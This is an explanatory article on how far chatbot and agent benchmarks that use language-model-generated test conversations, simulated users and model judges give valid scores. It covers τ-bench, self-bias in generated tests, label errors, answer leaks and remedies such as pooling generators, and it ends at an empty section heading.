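# Validity of chatbot evaluations that use model-generated test conversations

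## What model-generated test conversations are and what their scores are meant to show

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. An agent is a chatbot that can also act for them, for instance by changing an order or booking a flight. Nearly all of today's chatbots and agents run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce more text. Developers can test such a system by watching many people use it, but that is slow and expensive, so they often have a language model play the user instead. The model may write the user's messages in advance or respond live during the conversation. The test produces a score, such as the percentage of requests that an agent resolved, and people take that score to show how well the system would serve real customers. The validity of the evaluation is the degree to which the evidence supports that interpretation.

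### Roles and arrangements

Such a test involves several roles. The system under test is the chatbot or agent whose performance the test is meant to measure. The generator is a language model that writes questions, labels for the right answers, or whole dialogues before the test begins. The simulated user is a language model that plays the user during the test and responds to each of the system's replies. The judge is a language model that scores the conversation or its outcome. Many tasks have a correct answer, such as the right refund or the solution to an equation, and an ordinary computer program can often score these without a judge.

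One model can fill more than one role in a test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, point out that language models in current benchmarks both write the user's turns and rate the agent's work. But the simulated user and the system under test must have different information, because a system that had all of the user's information could finish the task without a conversation. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, describe the set-up as a loop in which the simulated user writes a message from its own private information and the conversation so far, and the system under test replies from different information and the same conversation.

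*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces UI-Tau Bench, a recent example of a benchmark with model-generated tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 receives a customer's records, a goal and a database. It proposes a chain of look-ups for that goal, runs the chain, and picks the action that should follow. The task is kept only if the action runs and leaves the database in exactly the intended state. Ordinary software performs this check, which confirms that the task has a solution.

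Developers put these parts together in four common ways. In the simplest, the generator writes a fixed list of user messages, and every system under test receives it. Dou and colleagues sorted earlier benchmarks by whether the user reacts to the replies, and they list MT-Bench (2023) among those with pre-defined questions. Its follow-up question is written before the system answers the opening one. People wrote MT-Bench's questions, but a generator can write a similar list in minutes.

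A generator can also write both sides of a whole dialogue. The system under test then reads the transcript and supplies the next reply, or answers questions about what the user said earlier. Some teams use two models, one writing as the user and one as the assistant, and start them from a seed conversation, as *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025) describes. In both cases, the system under test had no part in the earlier turns, so it could not, for example, ask a clarifying question that might have prevented a later misunderstanding.

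In self-chat, a chatbot talks to itself. Each of its replies becomes its next input, so it writes everything after the opening line.

The remaining arrangement is a live simulated user, which Zhou and colleagues call dominant for interactive tests. The simulated user has a goal that the system under test does not know, and their replies to each other determine the course of the conversation.

### One τ-bench task from start to finish

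The best-known test with a live simulated user is τ-bench, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes as widely adopted. Yao, Shinn and colleagues built it at the company Sierra to measure how well agents serve customers while following a company's rules (*τ-bench*, 2024). Tau stands for "tool-agent-user". The benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. People wrote the customers' instructions, so the language model's main job is to play the customer.

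In one of the retail tasks, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who lives in the 19122 postcode area. He wants to exchange the mechanical keyboard in his delivered order for a similar one with clicky switches, and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting, he will take one without backlighting. He is detail-oriented and wants everything settled in one go. Only the simulated user receives the instruction containing these details.

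The agent instead starts with a written policy for the shop and a set of tools, which are commands that read or change the shop's database. The simulated user opens the conversation with a request. The agent must identify the customer, find the order, look up which keyboards and thermostats are in stock, tell the customer the options, and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. The simulated user receives the agent's messages but not its commands. It ends the conversation when its goal appears to be met or out of reach.

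The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to collect both items before it submits anything. In the transcript that Yao and colleagues include, the agent exchanged one item first, and its attempt to exchange the other failed. τ-bench gives this a score of zero, though a customer might have considered it half a success.

Each task comes with the action or actions that a correct agent would take; for Rossi, that is a single exchange covering both items. After the conversation, a program checks that the database is identical to the one those actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for required information as a string of characters. If a customer asks how much a refund will be, for example, the correct figure must appear in the messages. The agent scores one if it passes both checks and zero otherwise. No judge reads the conversation, so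 the agent's politeness and the number of questions it asks do not affect the score.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent solves the Rossi task in six of eight attempts, its ordinary success rate is 75%. Of the 70 ways to pick four of those eight attempts, only 15 include no failures, so its pass^4 on this task is about 21%. A company that serves thousands of customers like Rossi has reason to care about the lower number.

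Later versions keep this design and expand on it. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that τ²-bench adds 114 telephone support tasks in which the customer can also use tools, just as a person might restart a phone on an agent's advice. The maintainers named a March 2026 version τ³-bench, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

### Why developers replace people with models

The most obvious reason to use simulated users is cost. In 2024, Yao and colleagues spent about 60 cents per task on the agent and the simulated user together. Saving time matters as much. Conversations with people lasted more than twenty minutes on average in a study by Dou and colleagues, who note that the effort of recruiting people often limits such studies to a few models. A developer who changes an agent's prompt daily cannot recruit new people to test each version.

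Simulated users also make tests easier to repeat. Two studies with people are hard to compare because the people differ. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, add that records of past conversations cover only the version of the system that was running at the time, and that testing a new version on live customers exposes them to its faults. A developer can run a simulated user on any version, as often as they like. They can also adjust the simulated user gradually, for example by making it a little less patient and keeping everything else the same, to see how the success rate changes.

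A simulated user is a language model, so two runs of the Rossi task will differ in wording and sometimes in outcome. The average over many runs is repeatable, but the test changes if the provider alters or withdraws the model.

### Simulated users before language models

Researchers had the same motives in the 1990s and 2000s, when they built spoken dialogue systems, telephone programs for tasks such as booking flights. They had to decide when such a program should ask, confirm or apologise. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes the usual procedure, in which experts designed a few strategies by hand, built a system for them and tested it on real users. A statistically reliable result required many users, so each round of improvement was slow and costly. The order in which users tried the strategies could also bias the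 results.

The simulators of that period produced actions, such as "state the departure city", rather than sentences. Some followed handwritten rules and always gave the same response in the same situation. Others were statistical. In 1997, Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed choosing the user's next action according to its probability given only the system's last action. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young pointed out in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005) that each response then fitted the question before it, but the simulated caller could change destination from one turn to the next. Later simulators had a fixed goal, the forerunner of Rossi's secret instruction. In the "agenda-based" kind, which *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes, the program draws a goal at random, hides it from the dialogue system, and maintains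 a stack of things that the user still has to say.

Researchers were already asking how well simulated callers imitated real ones. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young used 697 recorded travel-booking dialogues to compare the two on measures such as dialogue length, mix of actions and success rate. These simple statistics were enough to tell real callers from simulated ones.

Self-chat scoring addressed a different problem, which was that developers of small-talk chatbots depended on people's ratings because small talk has no goal to achieve and no correct answer. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) collected 565 ratings from people who chatted with twelve bots. They then fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from measurable features of the conversation, such as its emotional tone, how closely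 each reply related to the one before, and how often a speaker asked a question. Next they had each bot talk to itself for 100 conversations of ten turns and scored those conversations with a formula fitted only on the other bots. The scores correlated with people's ratings at above 0.7 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation), compared with below 0.5 for earlier automatic measures.

That was a good result for 2019, but a narrow one, because the twelve bots were variants of only three designs. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggested that self-chat may work partly because it keeps the bot on material like its training data, which human users don't do. They also advised against training a bot to raise its own self-chat score, and recommended training it with an outside conversation partner instead.

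Language models removed the old restriction on what a simulated user could say. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) reviews three generations of simulators: rules, then neural networks trained on recorded dialogues, then language models with a persona. It notes that rule-based simulators are stable and cheap but break easily when the conversation departs from what was expected. A current model can play Rossi from a paragraph of instructions, with no training dialogues. But developers lost control in the exchange. Balog and Zhai list among the new simulators' weaknesses the difficulty of holding them to human limits such as fatigue and poor memory.

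### Which claim the score has to support

A test is valid only for a particular claim. It supports the claim "This model succeeds 78% of the time with customers" only if the measured rate is close to the rate with real customers. The claim "Model A beats model B" is about order, so it could still be true even if both measured rates were far too high.

Two kinds of error correspond to these claims. Level error is the gap between the measured score and the score with real users, regardless of how the models rank. Zhou and colleagues measured 63.6% success with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, using the same agent and the same τ-bench tasks. Ranking error is putting the models in the wrong order. The invented figures below show how one error can occur without the other. Assume that each figure comes from enough conversations that chance has no effect.

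| | Success with real customers | Test with an easy simulated user | Test with items that suit model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 76% | 57% |
| Model B | 58% | 74% | 58% |
| Model C | 56% | 72% | 59% |

The easy simulated user adds 16 points to every model. A company that promises its customers the 76% will disappoint them, but a company that merely wants the best of the three will correctly pick model A. On the items that suit model C, no score is off by more than three points and the average of the three is exactly right. The order is backwards. (A ranking error always needs some gap in the individual scores, since perfect scores would give a perfect order, but when models are close a small gap is enough.)

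We can treat each measured score as the model's real score plus a shift shared by all models and a shift specific to that model. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the shared shift but leaves the difference between their specific shifts. The two models' order flips when that difference favours the weaker model by more than its real deficit.

Balog and Zhai draw some reassurance from how search engines are tested. The standard tests use incomplete lists of relevant documents, but the engines' relative performance tends to stay the same despite the omissions. An imperfect simulated user could be useful in the same way if its imperfections affect all models alike. Evaluators need to check this for conversational tests, especially when one of the competing models also wrote the test.

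The meaning of "succeeds" also depends on the claim being made. Balog and Zhai distinguish between what users gain from an interaction and the effort it takes them. τ-bench measures only the gain. An agent that asked Rossi thirty questions before making the right exchange would score the same as one that asked five, so a τ-bench score cannot by itself support a claim about customer satisfaction.

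### Two ways to check validity

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes content validity from concurrent validity. Content validity is how closely the test conversations resemble the ones that people really have with chatbots. One question is whether a man with the wrong keyboard would give his name, postcode, order number and both requests in his opening message, or just write "hi, need to return something". Concurrent validity is whether the test gives about the same outcome as a test with real conversations. For the Rossi task, checking this means comparing how often the agent makes the right exchange when a person plays Rossi and when a model does.

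Liu and colleagues observe that developers often check only concurrent validity, but agreement with results from people on one set of models need not carry over to the next. For example, a simulated user might volunteer every detail at once. If all the agents under test are good at asking for missing details, their results with the simulated user and with people may still agree well. A new agent that never asks would lose nothing with the simulated user but fail with customers. Developers could not have foreseen this from the earlier agreement, though they might have by reading the conversations.

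Realistic conversations do not guarantee a correct score either, because the answer on file may be wrong or the judge may be poor.

Researchers often measure agreement by correlating the models' scores from simulated users with their scores from people. In the table above, the easy simulated user would have a perfect correlation of 1 while overstating every model's score by 16 points. Correlation is evidence about how the models rank, so a claim about how often they succeed requires comparing the success rates directly. The people in the comparison must also be representative of the people the claim is about. Zhou and colleagues' participants played customers from written instructions, and someone whose own money is at stake may be less patient.

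### Where overstatement comes from

A generator may write items that suit its own tendencies, which gives it an advantage over other models on that test (self-bias). The conversation may contain information that the system under test was supposed to find out (an answer leak). A simulated user may be clearer, more patient and more forthcoming than real customers. A judge may be lenient with every system, or it may overrate its own model's output (self-preference). The training data of the system under test may have included the test material or something close to it (contamination), which raises the scores of only the models that trained on it.

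## Choosing which model writes the test items

Suppose an online shop wants to compare three models for its customer service agent. It asks one of them to write 500 customer questions and their correct answers. This is cheap and quick. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that BenchMaker, its test-generation method, takes less than half a minute and costs half a cent per item. But self-bias will probably give the model that wrote the questions an advantage over the other two, so the shop may pick the wrong model.

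A model-written test can be too easy, which is a separate problem from self-bias. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The new questions often met the original guidelines, but models found them easier than the questions people had written. By itself, that difference makes scores too high overall.

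### Measuring the advantage

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compare a model's standing on its own test with its standing on a human-written test of the same skill. They can't compare the raw scores, because one test may be harder than the other. Instead they divide the model's score on each test by the average score of a group of reference models on that test, and subtract:

self-bias = (model's score ÷ reference average, on its own test) − (model's score ÷ reference average, on the human-written test)

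Suppose a model scores 0.80 on the test it wrote and 0.66 on the human-written test, while the reference models average 0.70 and 0.64. The ratio of its score to the reference average is 1.14 on its own test and 1.03 on the human-written one, so its self-bias, the difference between the ratios, is about 0.11. If its ratio on its own test had also been 1.03, it would have scored about 0.72 there, so writing the test raised its score by about 0.08.

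The division cancels any difference in difficulty that multiplies every score by the same factor. For example, a test that raised every model's score by 10% would show no self-bias. The formula therefore detects errors in how the models rank, but not errors that scale all their scores equally.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests with BenchMaker and then answer each other's tests. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60%, those figures would equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points. A few models did worse on nearly all the generated tests than on the human-written ones, apparently because the human-written questions had leaked into their training data.

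### Why wrong labels matter most

A label is the answer recorded as correct for a test item. Suppose a shop keeps 10% of the price when a customer returns opened goods, and the model that writes the test items tends not to apply this rule. It writes a question about an opened $100 kettle and labels $100 as the correct refund. When the same model is tested, it fails to apply the rule again and its answer of $100 counts as correct, while a better model's answer of $90 counts as wrong.

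Suppose the generator writes a test of 100 questions and labels ten of them wrongly. When it takes the test, it repeats its mistake on eight of those ten and answers the other two correctly, while a rival model answers all ten correctly. Each model also answers 72 of the remaining 90 questions correctly. The generator then scores 80 and the rival 72. With correct labels, the generator would have scored 74 and the rival 82, so the wrong labels reverse the ranking.

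Yuan and colleagues estimated the effect of labels by keeping the human-written questions and replacing the answers with the model's own. This alone gave the model an advantage of 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. To estimate the effect of style, they had the model rephrase the human-written questions and kept the human answers, which gave advantages of 0.021 and 0.006. A model may also write questions on topics it happens to be good at. To estimate this effect, they needed someone else to reword and answer the model's own questions. Hiring people to do this for every model was impractical, so they used OpenAI's o3-mini, and the estimated effect of topic was 0.025 and 0.008.

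Wrong labels thus make up 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. That sum is 0.137 in mathematics and 0.068 in language understanding, more than the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured directly, so the causes must overlap. One likely reason is that a model that picks topics it knows well also makes fewer mistakes in labelling them, whereas the label experiment used questions the model had not picked. The topic figures are the least reliable, because o3-mini also makes mistakes and may share some of them with the two other OpenAI models among the seven.

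The advantage from labelling does not depend on these particular models. Yuan and colleagues prove that models agree with their own answers, on average, at least as often as with answers drawn from the whole group. Take a question with two plausible answers, X and Y. Model A answers X 90% of the time and model B answers X 30% of the time. Two attempts by A agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two attempts by B agree with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. An attempt by A agrees with one by B with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. The calculation never uses the correct answer. (The result holds for the average and not for every model. A hesitant model can agree with a confident one more often than with itself.)

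Having the generator check its own work is of limited help. BenchMaker has the model verify each step, answer its own question several times, and reconsider the label if its most frequent answer differs. This catches occasional mistakes, but not those the model makes every time. It could also add to self-bias when the model replaces a label with its most frequent answer and that answer is wrong. Graded by o3-mini, 88% of the labels in the seven models' tests were correct, ranging from 82% for Qwen-Plus to 93% for QwQ-32B.

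### Texts that suit their author

Self-bias also appears in tasks that have no correct label, such as translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction, and all three models translated every text. Xu and colleagues chose languages for which models have little training data, such as Bemba, spoken in Zambia, and Aymara, spoken in the Andes. From Chinese into English, all three models scored so close to the maximum that there was little room for one to outscore another.

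The three translations of each text were ranked from 1 (best) to 3. A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means the model does better on its own test. The table gives the average ranks for translation from four languages into English when the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations.

| | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
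|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranks first on the test it wrote. Claude ranks last on the other two tests, and its self-bias is 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55.

This formula treats the other models' rankings as the truth, but those models are biased too. When Gemini and GPT-4.1 rank themselves first, they push Claude down, so Claude would look self-biased even if its own test were fair. Yuan and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by comparing against a human-written test, but such tests are scarce for Bemba.

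Xu and colleagues also scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a program unrelated to the three models, to separate the effect of writing the test from that of judging it. Claude's self-bias was only −0.093 with MetricX-QE, so most of its advantage came from favoring its own translations as a judge. Judging made much less difference for GPT-4.1, whose self-bias was −0.239 with MetricX-QE and −0.294 when it also judged.

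Texts are easier for the model that wrote them partly because models avoid texts they cannot handle. Xu and colleagues asked each model for texts in Bemba, with or without an English translation. Translations of Gemini's texts had an average error score of 8.5 when Gemini wrote the text alone and 2.7 when it also had to supply a translation. GPT-4.1 and Claude showed the same tendency, though much more weakly. A model that writes customer questions and must supply the correct refund for each will presumably also tend to choose refunds it can work out.

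Asking for the text alone did not remove self-bias, however, because each model also has habits of style. In Bemba and Aymara, a model's texts on different topics resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts. Gemini repeated the same four-word sequences at least ten times in 22% of its texts, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1 and none for Claude. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini wrote a single word dozens of times, but when it translated the text, it produced a normal English sentence about using phones for "various other activities". Overall, when translating, Gemini removed its own repetitions somewhat more often than the other two models did.

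When the models wrote in English, their texts were about equally varied and self-bias stayed within 0.15 of zero. The instructions were the same in every language and asked for different topics, lengths and styles, but they did not ensure enough variety in the languages that the models handle poorly.

### How far this applies to chatbots

Exam questions and translations from Bemba differ greatly from customer service chats. Xu and colleagues tested whether their result holds for chatbots in a second experiment, which used the format of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 each wrote prompts, all three answered them, and the model that had written the prompts scored the answers from 1 to 6. In English, self-bias was −0.018 for Gemini, +0.005 for Claude and −0.205 for GPT-4.1. In Bemba, it was −0.385, −0.180 and −0.218, respectively.

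Xu and colleagues conclude that self-bias is close to zero in languages that models know well. This is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was about as large in English as in Bemba, and it was −0.208 in Korean. GPT-4.1 was responsible for both the prompts and the scoring, so the experiment doesn't show which of them gave it an advantage. The prompts were also single messages, not conversations, and few customers would type one of the English examples, "what unseen current shapes the City's final line?"

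Earlier work used shorter and more realistic messages. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, had six models write requests like those people make to a voice assistant or a flight information line, and then identify what the user wanted. Their "bias factor" compares a model's lead over the average on its own data with its lead on the other models' data. It was 0.113 for GPT-4o and 0.137 for GPT-4o mini on the flight enquiries, but slightly negative for both on the voice assistant requests. They concluded that small models are biased towards their own data and large ones are not, although GPT-4o had a higher average bias than GPT-4o mini. Later results with stronger models make that conclusion hard to defend.

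Search queries are another kind of short user message. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, used 82 queries, of which people wrote 51, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older model, wrote 13. Search systems tended to score higher on the model-written queries, and Rahmani and colleagues report that systems built on GPT gained from GPT-4's queries in particular. They base this on plots of the scores. They tested statistically whether GPT-4 favours such systems when it judges the results, but not whether its queries give them an advantage, and 18 queries are too few to settle that question.

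The best evidence on conversations comes from *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.5 to write pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about a document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. In one conversation of each pair, the assistant makes a single planted mistake, such as contradicting itself or forgetting an instruction the user gave earlier. The 21 models being tested had to say which conversation was better, which turn contained the mistake, and what kind of mistake it was. They got credit only if all three answers were right.

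Tang and colleagues then repeated the procedure with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator. GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd place to 7th, and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd. The order of the other 19 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.979 between the two tests (1 would mean an identical order). Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times, although it had written neither test.

These labels came from the instructions for writing each conversation, not from the generator's attempt to answer a question. A label could still be wrong if the generator planted the mistake badly, but something else probably contributed. Perhaps a model recognises an "evasive" answer more easily when it wrote that answer from its own interpretation of the word. The exact ranks are somewhat uncertain because the second test had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the first. The models were also finding faults in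 finished conversations, which is different from serving a customer.

The little evidence on live simulated users points the other way. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) describes a test of assistants that watch what a user does and offer help without being asked. The test paired three simulated users, powered by Claude, GPT-5-mini and Qwen, with four assistants. Success rates varied greatly with the simulated user, ranging from 13% to 26% with Claude and from 11% to 44% with Qwen. But the order of the assistants stayed the same, and Claude's offers had the highest acceptance rate with all three users. The four assistants ranged from GPT-5 to a very small Qwen model, though, so a modest bias would probably not have changed their order.

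Changing the simulated user can cause a level error. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same GPT-4o agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks differed by nearly nine points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer.

For an agent test, the risk depends on how much of the test the generator supplies. Humans wrote τ-bench's customer instructions, so no model has an author's advantage on them. In UI-Tau Bench, where Claude Opus 5 writes the tasks, the software check of the database should remove many wrong labels, though not all of them. For example, if a customer asks for "the smaller laptop", the generator might interpret this as the one with the smaller screen, and another model as the one with less storage. Both orders would run without errors, so the check could not determine which one the customer wanted.

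### Pooling generators and other remedies

Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy that uses several generator models throughout. First, each model lists attributes that questions might vary in, such as subject or number of reasoning steps, then draws up a new list from all the models' lists before writing its questions. In the next step, cross-paraphrasing, a randomly chosen model from the group rewords each question without changing its meaning. To correct the labels, all the models answer each question, and the generator assigns the final label after reviewing their answers and reasoning. Finally, Yuan and colleagues pool the questions into one test of the same size as before.

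The table shows what each step achieved with tests that BenchMaker generated. The correlation is between models' scores on the generated test and on the human-written one. (Self-bias with one generator differs a little from the figures above because this experiment used more reference models.)

| | Mathematics: self-bias | Mathematics: correlation | Language: self-bias | Language: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
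| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Shared topics only | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.075 | 0.69 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.68 |
| Label correction only | 0.111 | 0.83 | 0.058 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| All three, pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| All three, pooled with weights | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Pooling questions from several models accounts for most of the reduction in self-bias. Each question may still favour the model that wrote it, but each model wrote only a fraction of the test, and the others benefit from their own questions too. Equal pooling of three generators brought self-bias in mathematics down to 0.031, and pooling seven brought it down to 0.008. Writing more questions with the same generators does not have this effect, because a larger test reduces chance variation and self-bias is systematic.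 When Yuan and colleagues went from 50 to 200 questions per subtopic, self-bias in the equally pooled test stayed at 0.021.

Label correction reduced self-bias less than expected, given how much of the bias was attributed to label errors. In mathematics it removed only 8% of self-bias, compared with 11% for cross-paraphrasing, although it raised the correlation more. The procedure leaves the final choice of each label to the model that generated it, and the proportion of correct labels rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. A developer with a small budget for human work could probably do better by having a person decide the correct answers to questions on which the models disagree.

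The weights are meant to give less biased tests a larger share of the pool. The procedure starts with equal weights and computes each model's average score across all the tests. It then measures how strongly the scores on each generator's test correlate with these averages. Tests with stronger correlations get more weight, which changes the averages, and the calculation repeats until the weights settle. Each generator then contributes questions in proportion to its final weight.

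This procedure doesn't require a human-written test, so it can be used when none exists. But a test that agrees with the group can still be wrong. If most of the generators come from one company and share its models' mistakes, the procedure could give the most weight to the tests that contain those mistakes. Weighting also made almost no difference with three generators, so a small team can reasonably skip it. Self-bias in mathematics fell from 0.031 to 0.030 with three generators, compared with a drop from 0.008 to 0.005 with seven.

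Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full procedure reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). The correlation remains well below 1, so a test can have almost no self-bias and still differ from what people would have written.

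Xu and colleagues tried a remedy that needs only one generator. They measured how much each of its 200 texts resembled the others and kept the 50 most distinctive. With the independent scoring program, Gemini's self-bias was −0.207 on 50 texts chosen at random and −0.170 on the distinctive ones. GPT-4.1's went from −0.240 to −0.195, and Claude's from −0.053 to +0.045. The gain is modest, given that the generator has to write four times as many texts as the test needs. When each model also judged the translations, filtering made no clear difference for GPT-4.1.

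Another approach is to give the generator fewer decisions to make. *SOMA* (2026) tests how well models understand video, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is both its generator and one of the systems under test. Gemini only fills in fixed question templates, while rules derive the correct and incorrect answers from existing annotations. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a system that builds its test documents from templates without any language model. This rules out self-bias, but in a chatbot test it would also rule out much of what makes customers difficult, such as rambling or changing their minds.

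Paraphrasing has a similar drawback in conversational tests. A model that tidies up a customer's message may add the detail that the agent was supposed to ask about. Xu and colleagues also warn that the model doing the rewriting may introduce its own biases, so using several models is better than using one.

### When one generator is enough

Self-bias mainly affects the score of the model that wrote the test, so a test from a single generator can rank other models well if the generator is not a candidate. In the paper that introduced BenchMaker, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 500 questions for each of 13 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a widely used human-written exam. The scores of 12 models on the two tests correlated at 0.967. The correlation for a single generator in the table above was 0.68, no doubt partly because those tests had only 50 questions per subject.

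In a manual check of 80 of the generated questions, three had the wrong label and three had no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%. Yuan and colleagues show why these errors need not affect how the models rank. If two models do equally well on the faulty questions, those questions add the same amount to both scores, so they shrink the gap slightly but cannot reverse it.

That assumption is reasonable when neither model helped make the test, but it fails for the generator, which is especially likely to get credit on its own faulty questions. If 7.5% of the questions are faulty and the generator gets credit on 80% of them while a rival gets credit on 10%, the faulty questions give the generator a false lead of about five points.

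Xu and colleagues also got the same ranking of weaker models with all three of their generators. At translation involving Bemba, Gemma 3 27B came first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third, with average ranks of about 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4. The gaps between these models were wide, and Xu and colleagues recommend using a single strong generator only where it is much better than the models it tests. Results for the 19 bystanders in *RankJudge* suggest that a large gap is not always necessary, since several of them were about as good at the task as the two generators.

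Other models from the generator's family may also benefit, so it is safer to exclude the whole family from the comparison. *EpiQAL* (2026), a test of epidemiological reasoning, did this when checking its results. A Qwen model had written the original questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a second set from 50 of the articles. With all Qwen and DeepSeek models excluded, the rank correlations between the two sets were 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00 for the test's three parts. The 0.76 correlation shows that the choice of generator can affect the rankings even when no candidate is related to it.

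The shop from the beginning of this section can therefore have a fourth model from a different company write its 500 questions. If every good generator is also a candidate, the shop can pool questions from all three, or compare each pair of candidates only on questions written by the third. A second generator can also write a small extra set as a check. Tang and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 drop five places with only 150 new pairs of conversations, before filtering.

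## Keeping the answer out of the conversation

Even if an unrelated model writes the test, the conversation can reveal the answer. For example, if the agent in the τ-bench task could read Yusuf Rossi's instructions, it could make the exchange without asking what he wanted. Its success would show that it can operate a database, but not that it can find out what a customer needs.

The answer can leak into a test conversation when a single model writes both sides of the dialogue, when a simulated user knows the target answer and mentions it, or when the system under test reads background text containing the answer before the conversation starts. Leaks usually make scores too high. They can also make the ranking of systems wrong, because some systems exploit a leak more than others.

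### One author for both sides

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much easier a simulated conversation becomes when neither character's information is hidden. They used 90 social scenarios, such as haggling over an antique chair, in which two characters have private goals, and ran them in three settings. In the first, a single model saw both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole scene. In the second, two agents took turns speaking, and each could read the other's goals and secrets. In the third and most realistic, each agent saw only its own. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral each produced 450 dialogues per setting, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals from 0 to 10.

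| | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the whole scene | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Two agents who can read each other's goals | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Two agents who cannot | 6.95 | 7.49 |

Hiding the goals lowered GPT-3.5's score by half a point and Mixtral's by 0.81. Splitting the writing between two agents, with all information still shared, lowered GPT-3.5's score by another 0.99 but Mixtral's by only 0.10. So although the two models scored almost the same as sole authors, Mixtral scored clearly higher in the realistic setting.

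The reason for the high scores depended on the task. In a cooperative task, two strangers at a party had to discover which friend they had in common. Agents who could read each other's lists did about as well as a single author, and both did much better than agents who could not, so the high scores came from access to the information. In one single-author scene, a guest makes small talk and then asks about Jacob, the only name on both lists. The guest had five friends to choose from, so a guest who could not see the other list would have guessed right one time in five. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through a single-author dialogue, compared with 39% when the agents had separate information.

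In bargaining, separate agents did not match a single model writing both characters, even when they could see each other's goals. Buyer and seller reached a deal in 94% of the single-model dialogues, where the model can simply have both characters agree, but in only 30% of those between separate agents, who often walked away.

Reading the dialogues for realism would not have exposed the problem. The graduate students who compared them found the single-author dialogues more natural, partly because the separate agents were long-winded. Zhou, Su and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 single-author dialogues. Acting as a separate agent, the trained model closed 93% of its deals but barely improved at finding the mutual friend. It had learned to mention a name early, but it no longer had any way to determine which name was right.

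Models newer than GPT-3.5 and Mixtral also do worse when they have to work through conversation. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on a building task in which three "directors" each see one side of a block structure and instruct a builder. A lone builder who saw all three sides ended with 93.4% of the blocks in place. When the directors and builder all saw everything but had to work through instructions, the figure was 45.9%. Conversation doesn't explain the whole gap, because the lone builder was also given a choice of three legal moves, based on the real target, at each step.

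Developers therefore need to say which arrangement they used, but they often do not. Zhou, Su and colleagues had to read the code of a well-known 2023 simulation to learn that its first version resembled single-author writing.

### Film-seekers who named the film

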